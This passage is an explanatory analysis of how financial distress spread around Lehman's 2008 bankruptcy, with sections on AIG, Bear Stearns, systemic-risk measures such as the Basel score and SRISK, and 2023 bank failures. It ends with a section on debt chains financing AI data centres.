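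No general panic followed Drexel's failure, partly because Drexel was only about a ninth of Lehman's size, even after allowing for the growth of the American economy. Another reason was that few other large securities firms shared Drexel's main problem. The SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, told the Senate that Drexel had been "uniquely concentrated" in junk bonds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Calls Markets Strong*. Junk bond prices had already fallen about 15% in 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1990), so the trouble was no surprise.

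Officials put no money into Drexel but helped close it. Bernanke (2007), in *Drexel Burnham Lambert*, recalled that other firms had become reluctant to trade with Drexel, which made its positions hard to unwind. The Fed knew the clearing banks well and was able to address their concerns. By the time Breeden testified, Drexel had shed about three quarters of its business.

Bear Stearns was much more like Lehman. The FCIC, the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes a one-week run in March 2008 by Bear's repo lenders, hedge fund customers and derivatives counterparties. On the evening of 13 March, regulators learned that Bear expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning.

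Geithner (2008), in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, gave the Senate two reasons for preventing Bear Stearns from defaulting. Its derivatives counterparties would have rushed to sell collateral and replace their hedges in fragile markets. A default would also have made people doubt firms whose business models bore "some superficial similarity to Bear's", whether or not they were sound.

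The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* describes the two parts of the rescue. On Friday 14 March the New York Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan, against $13.8 billion of collateral, and got it back on Monday. Over the weekend JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear. To make the purchase possible, the New York Fed lent about $29 billion to a new company that took over $30 billion of Bear's assets. JPMorgan lent the remaining $1 billion or so and would take the first losses. It offered Bear's shareholders $2 a share, about 1.5% of the price a year earlier, and later raised the offer to $10.

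Unlike Lehman's customers and lenders, Bear's customers kept access to their accounts and its lenders got their money back. This suggests that official support can matter more than the type of business. However, the Fed also began lending to all large securities dealers that weekend, and markets had suffered six fewer months of losses than when Lehman failed, so we can't tell how much damage a Bear bankruptcy would have done.

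### An insurer that ran out of cash

AIG had far more equity for its size than Lehman, with assets 11 times its equity at the end of 2007, compared with about 25 times at Lehman in May 2008. AIG still ran out of cash a day after Lehman did, because of two businesses that had little to do with ordinary insurance. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) traces the losses in both.

The first was securities lending. AIG lent its life insurers' bonds to banks and dealers, usually for a month, and received cash as collateral. Most securities lenders keep much of such cash in safe short-term investments, but AIG had put 65% of its collateral into securities that depended on house prices or on the repayment of mortgages and other loans. When the banks and dealers returned the bonds, AIG had to return the cash, but it could no longer sell these investments at an acceptable price. On 15 September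 alone it had to pay out $5.2 billion.

The second was selling credit default swaps. AIG had sold protection on $527 billion of debt, but most of its losses came from $78 billion of swaps on complex securities backed largely by mortgages. Many contracts required AIG to post collateral only if the insured security lost more than a set percentage of its value, and that percentage depended on AIG's own credit rating.

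Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion security and must post collateral for any loss in its value beyond the first 4%. If the security loses 10% of its value, AIG owes $60 million of collateral. If a downgrade then removes the 4% threshold, AIG owes another $40 million at once, although the security's price hasn't changed.

All three main rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September. The collateral its counterparties demanded rose from $23.4 billion the previous Friday to $32.0 billion. AIG had posted $19.6 billion, which left it $12.4 billion short.

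On 16 September the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. The support available eventually reached $182.3 billion. Some of the money went to AIG's life insurers. Without it, eight of the eleven largest would have ended the year with negative regulatory capital. The New York Fed also set up two companies that bought mortgage securities linked to AIG and sold them for a total gain of $9.5 billion.

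AIG had a solvency problem as well as a shortage of cash. Its executives had called such investments "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full, but by October 2014, 36% of the securities in one portfolio and 59% of those in the other had been written down.

If AIG had gone bankrupt, its six largest CDS counterparties would have suffered painful but survivable losses on the collateral it owed them. McDonald and Paulson compared this unpaid collateral with each counterparty's equity. AIG owed the most to the French bank Société Générale, at $4.2 billion or 7.6% of the bank's equity. It owed Goldman Sachs $2.5 billion, or 5.4% of Goldman's equity.

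The indirect effects could have been much larger. Société Générale had about $30 of assets for every dollar of equity. If it had lost $4.2 billion and restored that ratio only by selling assets, it would have had to sell about $128 billion. The same calculation for all six banks gives $312 billion. This is an extreme case because a bank can also raise equity or accept higher leverage for a while. The estimates leave out AIG's $20 billion of commercial paper, more than three times what Lehman had outstanding.

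AIG was an insurer in name, but it funded mortgage assets with short-term money, much as a bank does. Counting the debt it insured, real estate made up 24% of its assets, close to the 21% at Citigroup. A regulator looking only at its type of business would have missed this similarity.

### A savings bank whose depositors were safe

Washington Mutual took deposits and made mortgages, and had no large derivatives business. Customers withdrew nearly $17 billion in the ten days after Lehman failed. On 25 September regulators seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion. *Contagion Effects in the Aftermath of Lehman's Collapse* (Dumontaux and Pop, 2013) lists the bankruptcy of Washington Mutual's parent as the second largest of an American company between 1980 and 2009.

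Washington Mutual's depositors had access to all their money the morning after the bank failed, and the deposit insurance fund paid nothing. But JPMorgan did not take on the bank's unsecured bonds, so the bondholders had claims only on whatever remained.

The day after the seizure, shares in Wachovia, a much larger bank, fell by more than a quarter. Wachovia lost more than $5 billion of deposits, and lenders began refusing to renew its short-term debt. Within days it agreed to be sold, first to Citigroup with government help and then to Wells Fargo without that help.

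Wachovia was in trouble partly because, like Washington Mutual, it held large amounts of a risky type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grew. The treatment of Washington Mutual's bondholders probably made matters worse, because investors in other banks' bonds saw that they could lose money too. Geithner later criticised the decision for this reason, while Sheila Bair, who ran the deposit insurer, defended it as the cheapest way to protect depositors. The timing supports Geithner's concern, but Wachovia's mortgages would have been a serious problem however regulators had treated the bondholders.

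### When a similar business does matter

Doubt about one firm can spread to others with the same business model, as Geithner had feared in Bear's case. According to the FCIC, the four investment banks that remained after Bear's sale shared several of its weaknesses: high leverage, overnight funding, dependence on securitisation, and large holdings of mortgage securities and other assets that were hard to sell.

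In *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Systemic Risk*, Helwege (2009) argues that most financial crises spread because firms are exposed to the same losses. She names ten firms that failed or suffered major losses from 2007, including Lehman, AIG, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. Lehman's bankruptcy filing listed none of the others as a major creditor, but all ten were exposed to mortgages. She concludes that rescuing the first firm does little for the others, because it doesn't repair their balance sheets. That is true of their mortgage losses but less convincing about their funding, since a rescue can also persuade lenders to keep renewing loans to the other firms.

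Dumontaux and Pop tested which firms investors worried about. They studied 380 American financial firms that survived Lehman's failure, each with more than $1 billion of assets, and measured their abnormal returns on 15 September. The average was 0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows how much returns differed between groups, some of which overlap.

| Group | Number of firms | Average abnormal return |
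|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 249 | 1.04% (not significant) |
| Savings institutions | 60 | 0.49% (not significant) |
| Investment services | 24 | −3.94% |
| Diversified financial services | 53 | −4.58% |
| Mortgage and specialty finance | 18 | −7.41% |
| Firms probably seen as too big to fail | 25 | −7.77% |

Mortgage firms and firms in Lehman's line of business were hit harder than ordinary banks. The largest fall was among firms that investors had probably expected the government to rescue, which suggests that Lehman's bankruptcy made investors less sure of a rescue. The cost of insuring financial firms' debt for five years also rose by an average of almost 0.9 percentage points.

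The researchers then compared the share price falls with each firm's finances. They were larger at firms with more debt, more bad loans, lower credit ratings or large claims on Lehman. Among firms other than banks, shares tended to fall further at those with more short-term borrowing, while long-term debt made almost no difference. Investors therefore seem to have distinguished between firms with similar businesses.

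The effect of a firm's finances is hard to separate completely from the effect of its type of business, because debt averaged 43% of assets at the firms that were not banks and 19% at the banks. The main regressions did not include the type of business, and they explained at most 38% of the differences in returns. News about Merrill Lynch and AIG also reached the market that day. The study is good evidence that firms' finances mattered, but it can't rule out an additional effect from being in the same business as Lehman.

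### How regulators score banks

The crisis left regulators needing a way to identify dangerous firms in advance. Staff of the FCIC (2010) gave three reasons why officials might consider a firm too important to fail: its size, its links to other important firms, and its visibility to the public. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, went further and gave large banks a score. The score has five parts, each weighted one fifth:

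- size
- interconnectedness, measured by what the bank owes to and is owed by other financial firms, and by the securities it has issued
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace services such as processing payments and holding clients' securities
- complexity, including derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- cross-border activity

For each part, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A share of 1% earns 100 points. The final score is the average of the five:

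score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) / 5

Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 1% of its substitutability, 4% of its complexity and 2.5% of its cross-border activity. Its score is the average of these shares in basis points, or (300 + 200 + 100 + 400 + 250) / 5 = 250. Banks that score at least 130 count as globally important, and those that score between 230 and 329 must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of their risk-weighted assets. If this bank has $500 billion of such assets, it must hold another $7.5 billion in capital.

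If the bank cuts its complexity share from 4% to 2.9%, its score falls to 228 and its requirement falls to 1%, or $5 billion. That gives banks a reason to reduce risky business, but also to shrink temporarily just before regulators measure them.

The Basel score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do and does not predict which bank will fail. It also reflects little about cash-flow health, so two banks could have the same score even if one borrowed overnight and the other for ten years. In 2015 the Federal Reserve partly fixed this by adopting a second score for American banks, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding. Because the Basel score depends on each bank's share of a total, it stays the same if every bank doubles its risks.

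### What share prices can add

Regulators receive much of the data for these scores only once a year. Economists have developed other measures from share prices, which change every day.

Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed one called CoVaR. It starts from value at risk, a loss so large that it should be exceeded only rarely, such as in one week out of 100. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular firm is in distress. The firm's contribution is the difference that its distress makes:

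ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the firm is in distress − system's value at risk when the firm is in its normal state

If the two figures are losses of 8% and 5%, the firm's ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points. This doesn't mean the firm would cause the extra loss, because CoVaR alone can't separate contagion from common exposure.

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed with others, estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a severe market fall:

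SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

Here D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of that value it would be expected to lose in the crisis, and k is the required ratio of equity to assets, often set at 8%. Suppose a bank has $900 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion, which would be expected to lose half their value. SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 50, or $26 billion. If investors become more optimistic and the shares rise to $160 billion, SRISK falls to about minus $2 billion, so the shortfall disappears even though the bank still owes $900 billion.

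Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK ranked Lehman and Bear Stearns among the most worrying firms as early as 2005. The result is impressive, but they obtained it after the crisis, when they knew which firms had failed. SRISK treats overnight debt the same as long-term debt, and neither measure works directly for a firm without traded shares.

### Archegos and the bank failures of 2023

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang, and used swaps with several banks to bet more than $100 billion on the shares of a few companies. The banks held the shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos. In March 2021 some of the shares fell and Archegos could not meet its margin calls. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

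The Basel scores cover only banks, so they could not have identified Archegos. They covered several of the banks that lost money, including Credit Suisse, and the extra capital made such losses easier to absorb. No panic followed. Markets were otherwise calm, and even Credit Suisse's loss was only a little over a tenth of its equity. Goldman Sachs had similar business with Archegos but sold the related shares sooner and lost little.

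Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion of assets. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend, and First Republic failed on 1 May.

None of the three was on the list of globally important banks. Yet after the first two failed, the American government protected all their depositors, including those above the insurance limit, on the grounds that losses could endanger the wider system. The Fed also offered banks loans against bonds at their full face value. American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022, so depositors had reason to look for other banks with the same weakness.

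SRISK would have given some warning about Silicon Valley Bank. Just before the run, the bank had about $195 billion of liabilities and a market value of about $16 billion. If we assume its shares would have halved in a crisis, the formula gives a shortfall of around $8 billion. But banks with trillions of dollars of assets can have much larger shortfalls, so a ranking by SRISK would not have put the bank near the top.

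The list did include Credit Suisse, which suffered a run the same month. The Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, backed by large central bank loans and a government guarantee. The scores therefore identified the one failing bank that was large, complex and international, but missed three smaller banks that became dangerous together because depositors saw the same weakness in each.

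## How much of the panic Lehman caused

Within two weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy, AIG, Washington Mutual and Wachovia all needed a rescue or a buyer. Some of this trouble would have come anyway, and economists disagree about how much of the panic to blame on Lehman. Their four main explanations overlap but differ on when markets should have worsened, which firms should have suffered most, and how much a direct link to Lehman should have mattered.

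| Main cause of the panic | When stress should have jumped | Which firms should have suffered most | Firms exposed to Lehman, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's failure | From 15 September | Lehman's creditors and clients, and firms that resembled it | Clearly worse off |
| Official statements about the bailout plan | From about 23 September | Banks in general | About the same |
| Shared mortgage losses | Gradually, from 2007 | Firms with the most bad mortgages | The same, if their mortgage losses were equal |
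| A run by short-term lenders | As soon as lenders took fright | Firms with the most short-term debt, sound or not | The same, if their short-term debt was equal |

### Lehman as the trigger

In a March 2009 television interview quoted by Helwege and Zhang, Bernanke compared a failing financial firm to a neighbour who smokes in bed and sets his house on fire. He said you might want to let it burn, but not if your own house is next door and the whole town is made of wood. Metrick distinguishes three ways a financial failure can spread, which he calls confidence, coordination and counterparty contagion. They correspond roughly to doubt about similar firms, withdrawal of funding, and direct loss.

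The timing in the funding markets fits this explanation well. Investors began leaving prime money market funds on the day Lehman filed, and some companies' overnight borrowing costs jumped the day after. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis The Endgame* lists repo, commercial paper, foreign exchange and structured credit among the markets that collapsed or had badly distorted prices right after the failure. The cause is clear for the Reserve Primary Fund, which broke the buck because it owned Lehman's debt, and none of the other explanations can account for that.

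Firms with links to Lehman also did worse than similar firms without them. Its hedge fund clients were about twice as likely to fail, and banks that had shared credit lines with it cut their lending more. AIG's troubles and the bailout plan affected both groups, so they can't easily explain the difference. But these comparisons measure only the extra harm to firms with links, so they miss any harm Lehman's failure did to both groups by frightening lenders away from firms in general.

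### The bailout plan

On Friday 19 September the Treasury announced it would propose a large rescue package. The following Tuesday, Paulson and Bernanke asked the Senate for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks, under what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The draft law was two and a half pages long and did not mention oversight.

The Stanford economist John Taylor thinks this did more damage than Lehman's bankruptcy. *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (Taylor, 2009) compares the dates of events with the Libor-OIS spread, which measures strain in lending between banks. *Lehman and the Financial Crisis* (Zingales and Cochrane, 2009) makes the same case using share prices and the cost of insuring banks' debt.

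| Date in 2008 | Event | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Last trading day before Lehman's bankruptcy | S&P 500 share index closes at 1,252 |
| 15 September | Lehman files for bankruptcy | Libor-OIS spread rises 0.18 percentage points |
| 19 September | Treasury guarantees money market funds and announces a rescue package | S&P 500 closes at 1,255 |
| 23 to 25 September | Paulson and Bernanke testify to Congress | Libor-OIS spread rises more than 0.60 points |
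| 10 October | Government makes clear it will put capital into banks | S&P 500 reaches 899, Libor-OIS spread peaks |

Zingales and Cochrane add that insuring banks' debt with CDS cost no more on 22 September than on 12 September. They argue that officials in effect told the public that the financial system was about to collapse, without explaining why or how they would spend the money, and that investors concluded banks were in much worse shape than they had thought. Taylor puts more weight on the government's unpredictability. It had rescued Bear Stearns' creditors, let Lehman fail and then rescued AIG, so nobody could tell what it would do next.

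The weakest part of this argument is its use of 19 September as evidence that Lehman's failure had done little harm. By then the Treasury had guaranteed money market funds, regulators had banned short sales of bank shares, and the rescue package was public, so share prices that day reflected both the failure and this support. Shares also recovered as investors learned that a rescue was coming, which counts against the claim that the rescue frightened them. Taylor could reply that the later details did the harm. But according to Money and Banking, when Congress first voted TARP down, shares fell so sharply that it voted again, so investors seem to have feared losing the plan more than they feared the plan itself.

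The choice of market measure also affects the answer. In an analysis described by Econlib (2009), a broader index of financial conditions had its largest three-day fall just after Lehman's bankruptcy. Averages can also hide large differences between banks. Tabor and Zhang (2019), in *Capital, Contagion, and Financial Crises*, show that share prices and CDS costs at the largest American banks moved closely together in early September but diverged on the 15th, when some banks did far worse than others.

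Even the testimony of 23 September was partly about Lehman. According to Ball, Bernanke told the senators that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had been given time to prepare for Lehman's failure. Bernanke later said he regretted not being more straightforward. Listeners could have concluded that the government had chosen to let a large firm fail and might do so again. Some of the rise in the spread over the next two days may therefore have been a delayed reaction to Lehman.

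Taylor called his research preliminary. In October 2009 he told Congress that Lehman's failure and the run on money market funds had been "a jolt to the markets", and that many other events had affected interest rates and share prices around the same time (Taylor (2009), in *Testimony*). Ferguson and Johnson (2010) found "scant evidence" that TARP rather than Lehman triggered the collapse. The run was already a week old when TARP was launched, so TARP can't have started it, though its clumsy launch may well have made October worse.

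### Banks with the same bad assets

Three members of the FCIC, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented from its main report. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (published by the Hoover Institution), they distinguish contagion from what they call a common shock. They argue that unconnected firms failed at about the same time because they had made similar bad bets on housing. They blame the panic on ten failures, mergers and restructurings in September, only one of which was Lehman's.

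There is good evidence that banks were in trouble well before then. Taylor and John Williams studied why the Libor-OIS spread rose in August 2007. If banks had only been short of cash, they should have paid more for all loans, with or without collateral. Instead, they found that the gap between interest rates on unsecured and secured loans had widened because lenders were afraid that borrowers would not repay, and that this gap explained most of the movement in the spread. Eisenbeis and Herring, in *FED Liquidity Policy during the Financial Crisis*, argue that the Fed kept treating the crisis as a temporary shortage of cash even as signs of insolvency grew.

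Money and Banking points out that SRISK, a measure of how much capital firms would lack in a severe market fall, exceeded $900 billion for the American financial system at the end of July 2008. That was more than the total capital of the 25 largest domestic banks. Lehman was not among the ten firms with the largest shortfalls. The blog's term for the system's shortfall, a "capital hole", is an overstatement, because the July figure shows how vulnerable firms were but not that they would have collapsed without a trigger.

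Shared losses are also a poor explanation for the timing. House prices had been falling for two years, and nothing about mortgages changed enough over one weekend to make investors withdraw hundreds of billions of dollars from money market funds.

#### Which banks suffered in the first week

Tabor and Zhang tested what the worst-hit firms had in common. They followed the share prices and CDS costs of 27 large American banks and investment banks from 1 to 19 September, using an equation of this form:

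price = firm effect + day effect + firm's own trend + φ × after × m

Here "after" is zero before 15 September and one from then on, and m is the characteristic being tested, such as the firm's capital. If φ is negative for share prices, firms with more of that characteristic did worse after Lehman failed.

Of the 15 characteristics the researchers tested, only three predicted both share prices and CDS costs in the expected direction: capital as a share of total assets, claims on Lehman, and how closely the firm's shares had moved with Lehman's between January 2007 and July 2008. The last was the best predictor. Once the researchers allowed for it, capital no longer mattered, and claims on Lehman had a weak effect, and only on share prices.

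Surprisingly, shares fell further at firms that held more liquid assets, and capital measured against risk-weighted assets gave no protection. The link with liquid assets probably arose because securities dealers, the firms that most resembled Lehman, tend to hold many of them, rather than because the assets themselves did harm.

Investors therefore marked firms down more for resembling Lehman than for being owed money by it. That counts against direct losses as the main channel, but it doesn't show which kind of resemblance mattered. Two firms' shares can move together because both own mortgages, because both borrow overnight, or because investors think of them as the same kind of business. The sample is also small, at 27 firms. The day effect removes whatever hit all of them equally, so the study can show why Morgan Stanley did worse than a regional bank, but not how much of the overall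 panic Lehman caused.

Tabor and Zhang also note that Lehman's bankruptcy petition listed Citibank with a claim of $138 billion, yet Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which were not among the largest creditors listed, came under more pressure. Citibank was claiming that money as a trustee for bondholders, which weakens the comparison.

### A run without chains of losses

Hal Scott, a law professor at Harvard, thinks governments misread the crisis. In Harvard Law School's *Containing Contagion*, he says the data do not support officials' fear, after Lehman failed, that AIG would default on its contracts, bring down Goldman Sachs and start a chain of failures. In *Connectedness and Contagion*, he argues that the real danger was an indiscriminate run by short-term creditors, which can make a sound firm insolvent by forcing it to sell assets cheaply. He uses the word "contagion" only for such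 runs. By his count, the American financial system still depended years later on $7.4 trillion to $8.2 trillion of uninsured short-term debt that lenders could withdraw, 60% of it owed by firms other than banks.

Scott is right that direct losses on Lehman did not cause a chain of failures, because those losses were small for nearly all its creditors. The run on money market funds that held no Lehman debt also fits his account.

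He goes too far in treating links between firms as unimportant. The money market run began when the Reserve Primary Fund took a direct loss on Lehman's debt. The loss would have been trivial for a firm with equity and long-term funding, but the fund had neither. Links between firms also caused harm other than bad debts, such as when hedge funds' assets were frozen in London.

The run was also selective. Investors withdrew more from money market funds with riskier assets and weaker sponsors, and large banks with more bad loans lost more overnight funding. Tabor and Zhang's results partly support Scott. Share prices fell more at firms that relied more on short-term funding from financial markets, but the cost of insuring these firms' debt did not rise more than at other firms.

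Scott and Bernanke therefore disagree mostly about how the panic spread. Both think it grew sharply after Lehman failed. The explanation based on shared losses is also easy to combine with theirs, because lenders had more reason to run from firms that might already be insolvent.

### Why nobody can give a percentage

In *Over The Cliff*, Mishkin (2010) calls Lehman's bankruptcy a key trigger but considers three other events at least as important: AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, and the struggle to get TARP through Congress. These causes are connected. Lehman's default brought down the Reserve fund, so Lehman was largely responsible for the damage from that run. AIG's losses came mainly from its own mortgage investments, although it might have lasted longer in a calmer week. The other events led to the struggle over TARP.

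Events can also make each other worse. Suppose the Libor-OIS spread would have risen by 0.5 percentage points if only Lehman had failed or only AIG had run out of cash, but by 2 points if both happened in the same week. Without either one of them, the rise would have been 1.5 points smaller. The two effects add up to 3 points, more than the whole rise, so there is no correct way to divide the rise between them.

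Market reactions on a single day have another weakness, which is that prices move only on the part of the news that investors did not expect:

observed move = (1 − p) × full effect

Here p is the probability that investors had already assigned to the event. If they thought on Friday that Lehman had a 60% chance of failing, then Monday's rise of 0.18 points implies a full effect of 0.45 points. Tabor and Zhang argue that the bankruptcy was a surprise, because most people expected another bank to buy Lehman. That would make p small, but probably not zero, because Lehman's shares had collapsed over the previous week. The same correction applies to the testimony on TARP, because investors had known since the previous Friday that a plan was coming.

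Finally, governments intervened quickly. The Fed lent to AIG one day after Lehman failed, and the Treasury guaranteed money market funds four days after the failure. Nobody knows how many more firms would have failed without this support, so the recorded damage probably understates what Lehman's failure could have done.

### If the Fed had rescued Lehman

Bernanke told the FCIC that he could have saved Lehman only by "breaking the law", because the firm lacked the collateral for a large enough loan. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury official, also lists a lack of legal authority among the government's main constraints, along with a reluctant Congress and the need to act quickly (Swagel 2009, in *The Financial Crisis*).

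Ball's case that the Fed could have lent is stronger. He estimates that Lehman's collateral for the Fed's lending facility for securities dealers could have lost about a third of its value before the Fed lost any money. The Fed refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary use the facility, and let the New York broker-dealer pledge only assets that had been on its books the previous Friday. A week later, the Fed began lending to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, partly because he did not want to become "Mr. Bailout", and that officials did not foresee how much damage the bankruptcy would do.

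Money and Banking objects to the Fed lending to a firm that may be insolvent, even against good collateral. Such a loan lets short-term creditors be repaid in full and leaves less for bondholders. It also makes investors suspect every other firm that borrows from the Fed, so sound firms avoid borrowing. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did borrow heavily that autumn, but the Fed kept borrowers' names secret until 2010. A public rescue of Lehman could have made investors more suspicious of firms that borrowed.

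Ball describes three possible outcomes if Lehman had received a loan. Barclays could have bought Lehman after its own shareholders voted, which would have taken a month or two. Lehman could have survived alone if it had moved its property into a separate company, as it planned to do in early 2009. Or it could have closed gradually, and its executives started planning a six-month wind-down on 14 September. Even a gradual closure would have given hedge funds time to move their assets and trading partners time to replace their contracts.

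A rescue would also have kept the Reserve Primary Fund from breaking the buck that week, which would probably have prevented the run on money market funds that followed. It would not have repaired AIG's mortgage investments or Washington Mutual's loans. Money and Banking expects that several other large firms would soon have needed help, and compares the financial system to a tinderbox. Zingales and Cochrane likewise think that the rescue of Bear Stearns only postponed worse trouble, and that each rescue encourages lenders to expect another.

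Postponing a panic can still help a great deal if officials use the time to strengthen banks. But officials in 2008 needed money from Congress to do that, and Congress at first rejected TARP even after Lehman had failed. If Lehman had stayed open, Congress might have refused for longer, and the next large failure could have come before banks had any new capital.

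## Who owes money to whom in AI infrastructure

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run their models on specialised chips in data centres, and a large data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent much of this equipment from firms that have borrowed money or rented from others to provide it. A user's payment can therefore pass through several firms before it reaches the lenders who paid for the building. If one firm pays less than it promised, the next has less money for its own bills, as in the chain of debts between firms A, B and C.

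### From a user to a lender

The table follows a payment along a typical route. One company can fill several of these roles, and many large technology firms own data centres outright.

| Who pays whom | Contract | If the payer stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| User pays AI developer | Subscription or charge for each use | The user loses access |
| Developer pays cloud company | Take-or-pay contract | The cloud company has a claim for the rest and needs a new customer |
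| Cloud company pays its lenders | Loan secured on chips | The lenders can take the chips and sell them |
| Cloud company pays data-centre owner | Lease, sometimes for 15 or 20 years | The owner needs a new tenant |
| Data-centre owner pays its lenders | Loan secured on the building and its rent | The lenders can take the building, and any guarantor has to pay |

A user can often cancel within a month, but the developer has usually committed to paying its cloud company for years. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer pays for an agreed amount of computing even if it uses less. If it signs up for $100 million of capacity a year and needs only $60 million, it still owes $100 million.

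The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, one of the few technology companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google's owner Alphabet. Or it may be an AI cloud company, a smaller firm such as CoreWeave that rents out computing for AI and often borrows to buy the equipment. Either can show the developer's contract to a lender as evidence of future income. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's business school, calls such contracts "quasi-credit". They raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets those companies borrow more and build more. If investors come to doubt the contracts, the companies lose value and can borrow and build less.

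A contract's cancellation terms matter as much as its length. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, by Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, points out that a ten-year contract is worth little to a lender if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

#### Loans against chips

Hepp estimates that AI cloud companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against their chips and other assets. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Faster ones displace them every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth.

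Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan and repays $20 million a year. After two years it owes $40 million. If it then defaults and the chips sell for only $30 million, the lenders lose $10 million. If the chip maker has given a residual value guarantee, promising that the chips will be worth at least $40 million at that date, the chip maker pays that $10 million instead. If several cloud companies default together and the sale of their used chips cuts the price to $15 million, the chip maker pays $25 million.

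Some borrowing goes through a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one set of assets and borrow against them. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created one to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. It buys chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to service the debt. Because the special-purpose company is the borrower, the debt does not appear on Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the special-purpose company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall.

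Because of that promise, the senior lenders, who have the first claim, charged an interest rate close to the one Broadcom pays. The junior lenders depend on the chips' value. Hepp warns that Broadcom's promise is weakest when lenders need it most, because a slump in AI that made Anthropic default would also hurt Broadcom's sales.

#### Leases that have not started

A data-centre developer can often borrow to build only after it has signed a tenant. American accounting rules generally put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet when the lease starts, not when it is signed. A company that signs a lease today for a building that opens in 2028 therefore reports no debt for it until then, even though the developer may already have borrowed against the lease.

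Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, which makes tenants prefer shorter leases. The building lasts much longer, so the landlord wants more security, and the tenant may guarantee the building's value at the end of the lease. Meta has given guarantees of up to $28 billion. *How to Read an AI Headline*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), quotes Meta's filing on its Louisiana campus, where the company has recorded no liability because it considers payment "not probable". Meta could owe both rent and a guarantee payment on the same buildings.

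### When less money enters the chain

An invented example shows how far a shortfall can spread. A developer owes a cloud company 100 a year. The developer earns 70 from users and raises the other 30 from investors. The cloud company has 20 in other income. It owes 25 in interest, which it pays first, and 60 in rent. Its landlord owes lenders 50, and a guarantor has promised to cover anything the landlord can't pay.

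| | Normal year | Investors stop | Developer's income also falls to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays cloud company | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Cloud company's total income | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Cloud company pays interest | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cloud company pays rent | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Landlord pays its lenders | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Guarantor pays the lenders | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If investors stop putting in money, the developer breaks its contract, but the other companies can still pay what they owe. The cloud company has 90, which covers its interest and rent and leaves 5. If the developer's income then falls to 50, the cloud company has only 45 left for rent after paying interest. The landlord passes on all 45, and the guarantor has to pay the missing 5.

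The developer has paid 50 less than it promised. The cloud company's normal surplus absorbs 35 of this and the landlord's absorbs 10, and the guarantor covers the remaining 5. The landlord's lenders get their full 50 without the guarantor's help as long as the developer pays at least 55.

If the guarantor had promised to cover the rent, it would owe 15 instead of 5, and the landlord would keep its usual surplus of 10. If the cloud company had committed its normal surplus of 35 to buying new chips, it would be 30 short as soon as the investors stopped providing money, even though users were still paying as much as before.

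### The Ohio campus

One of the largest AI infrastructure projects is the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building the campus and leasing it to OpenAI. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, guarantees part of the arrangement.

OpenAI has agreed to take up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a site in Ohio, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due by 2028, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle (2026). One gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 American homes. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives 10 gigawatts for the same site, probably because it counts electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for the computers.

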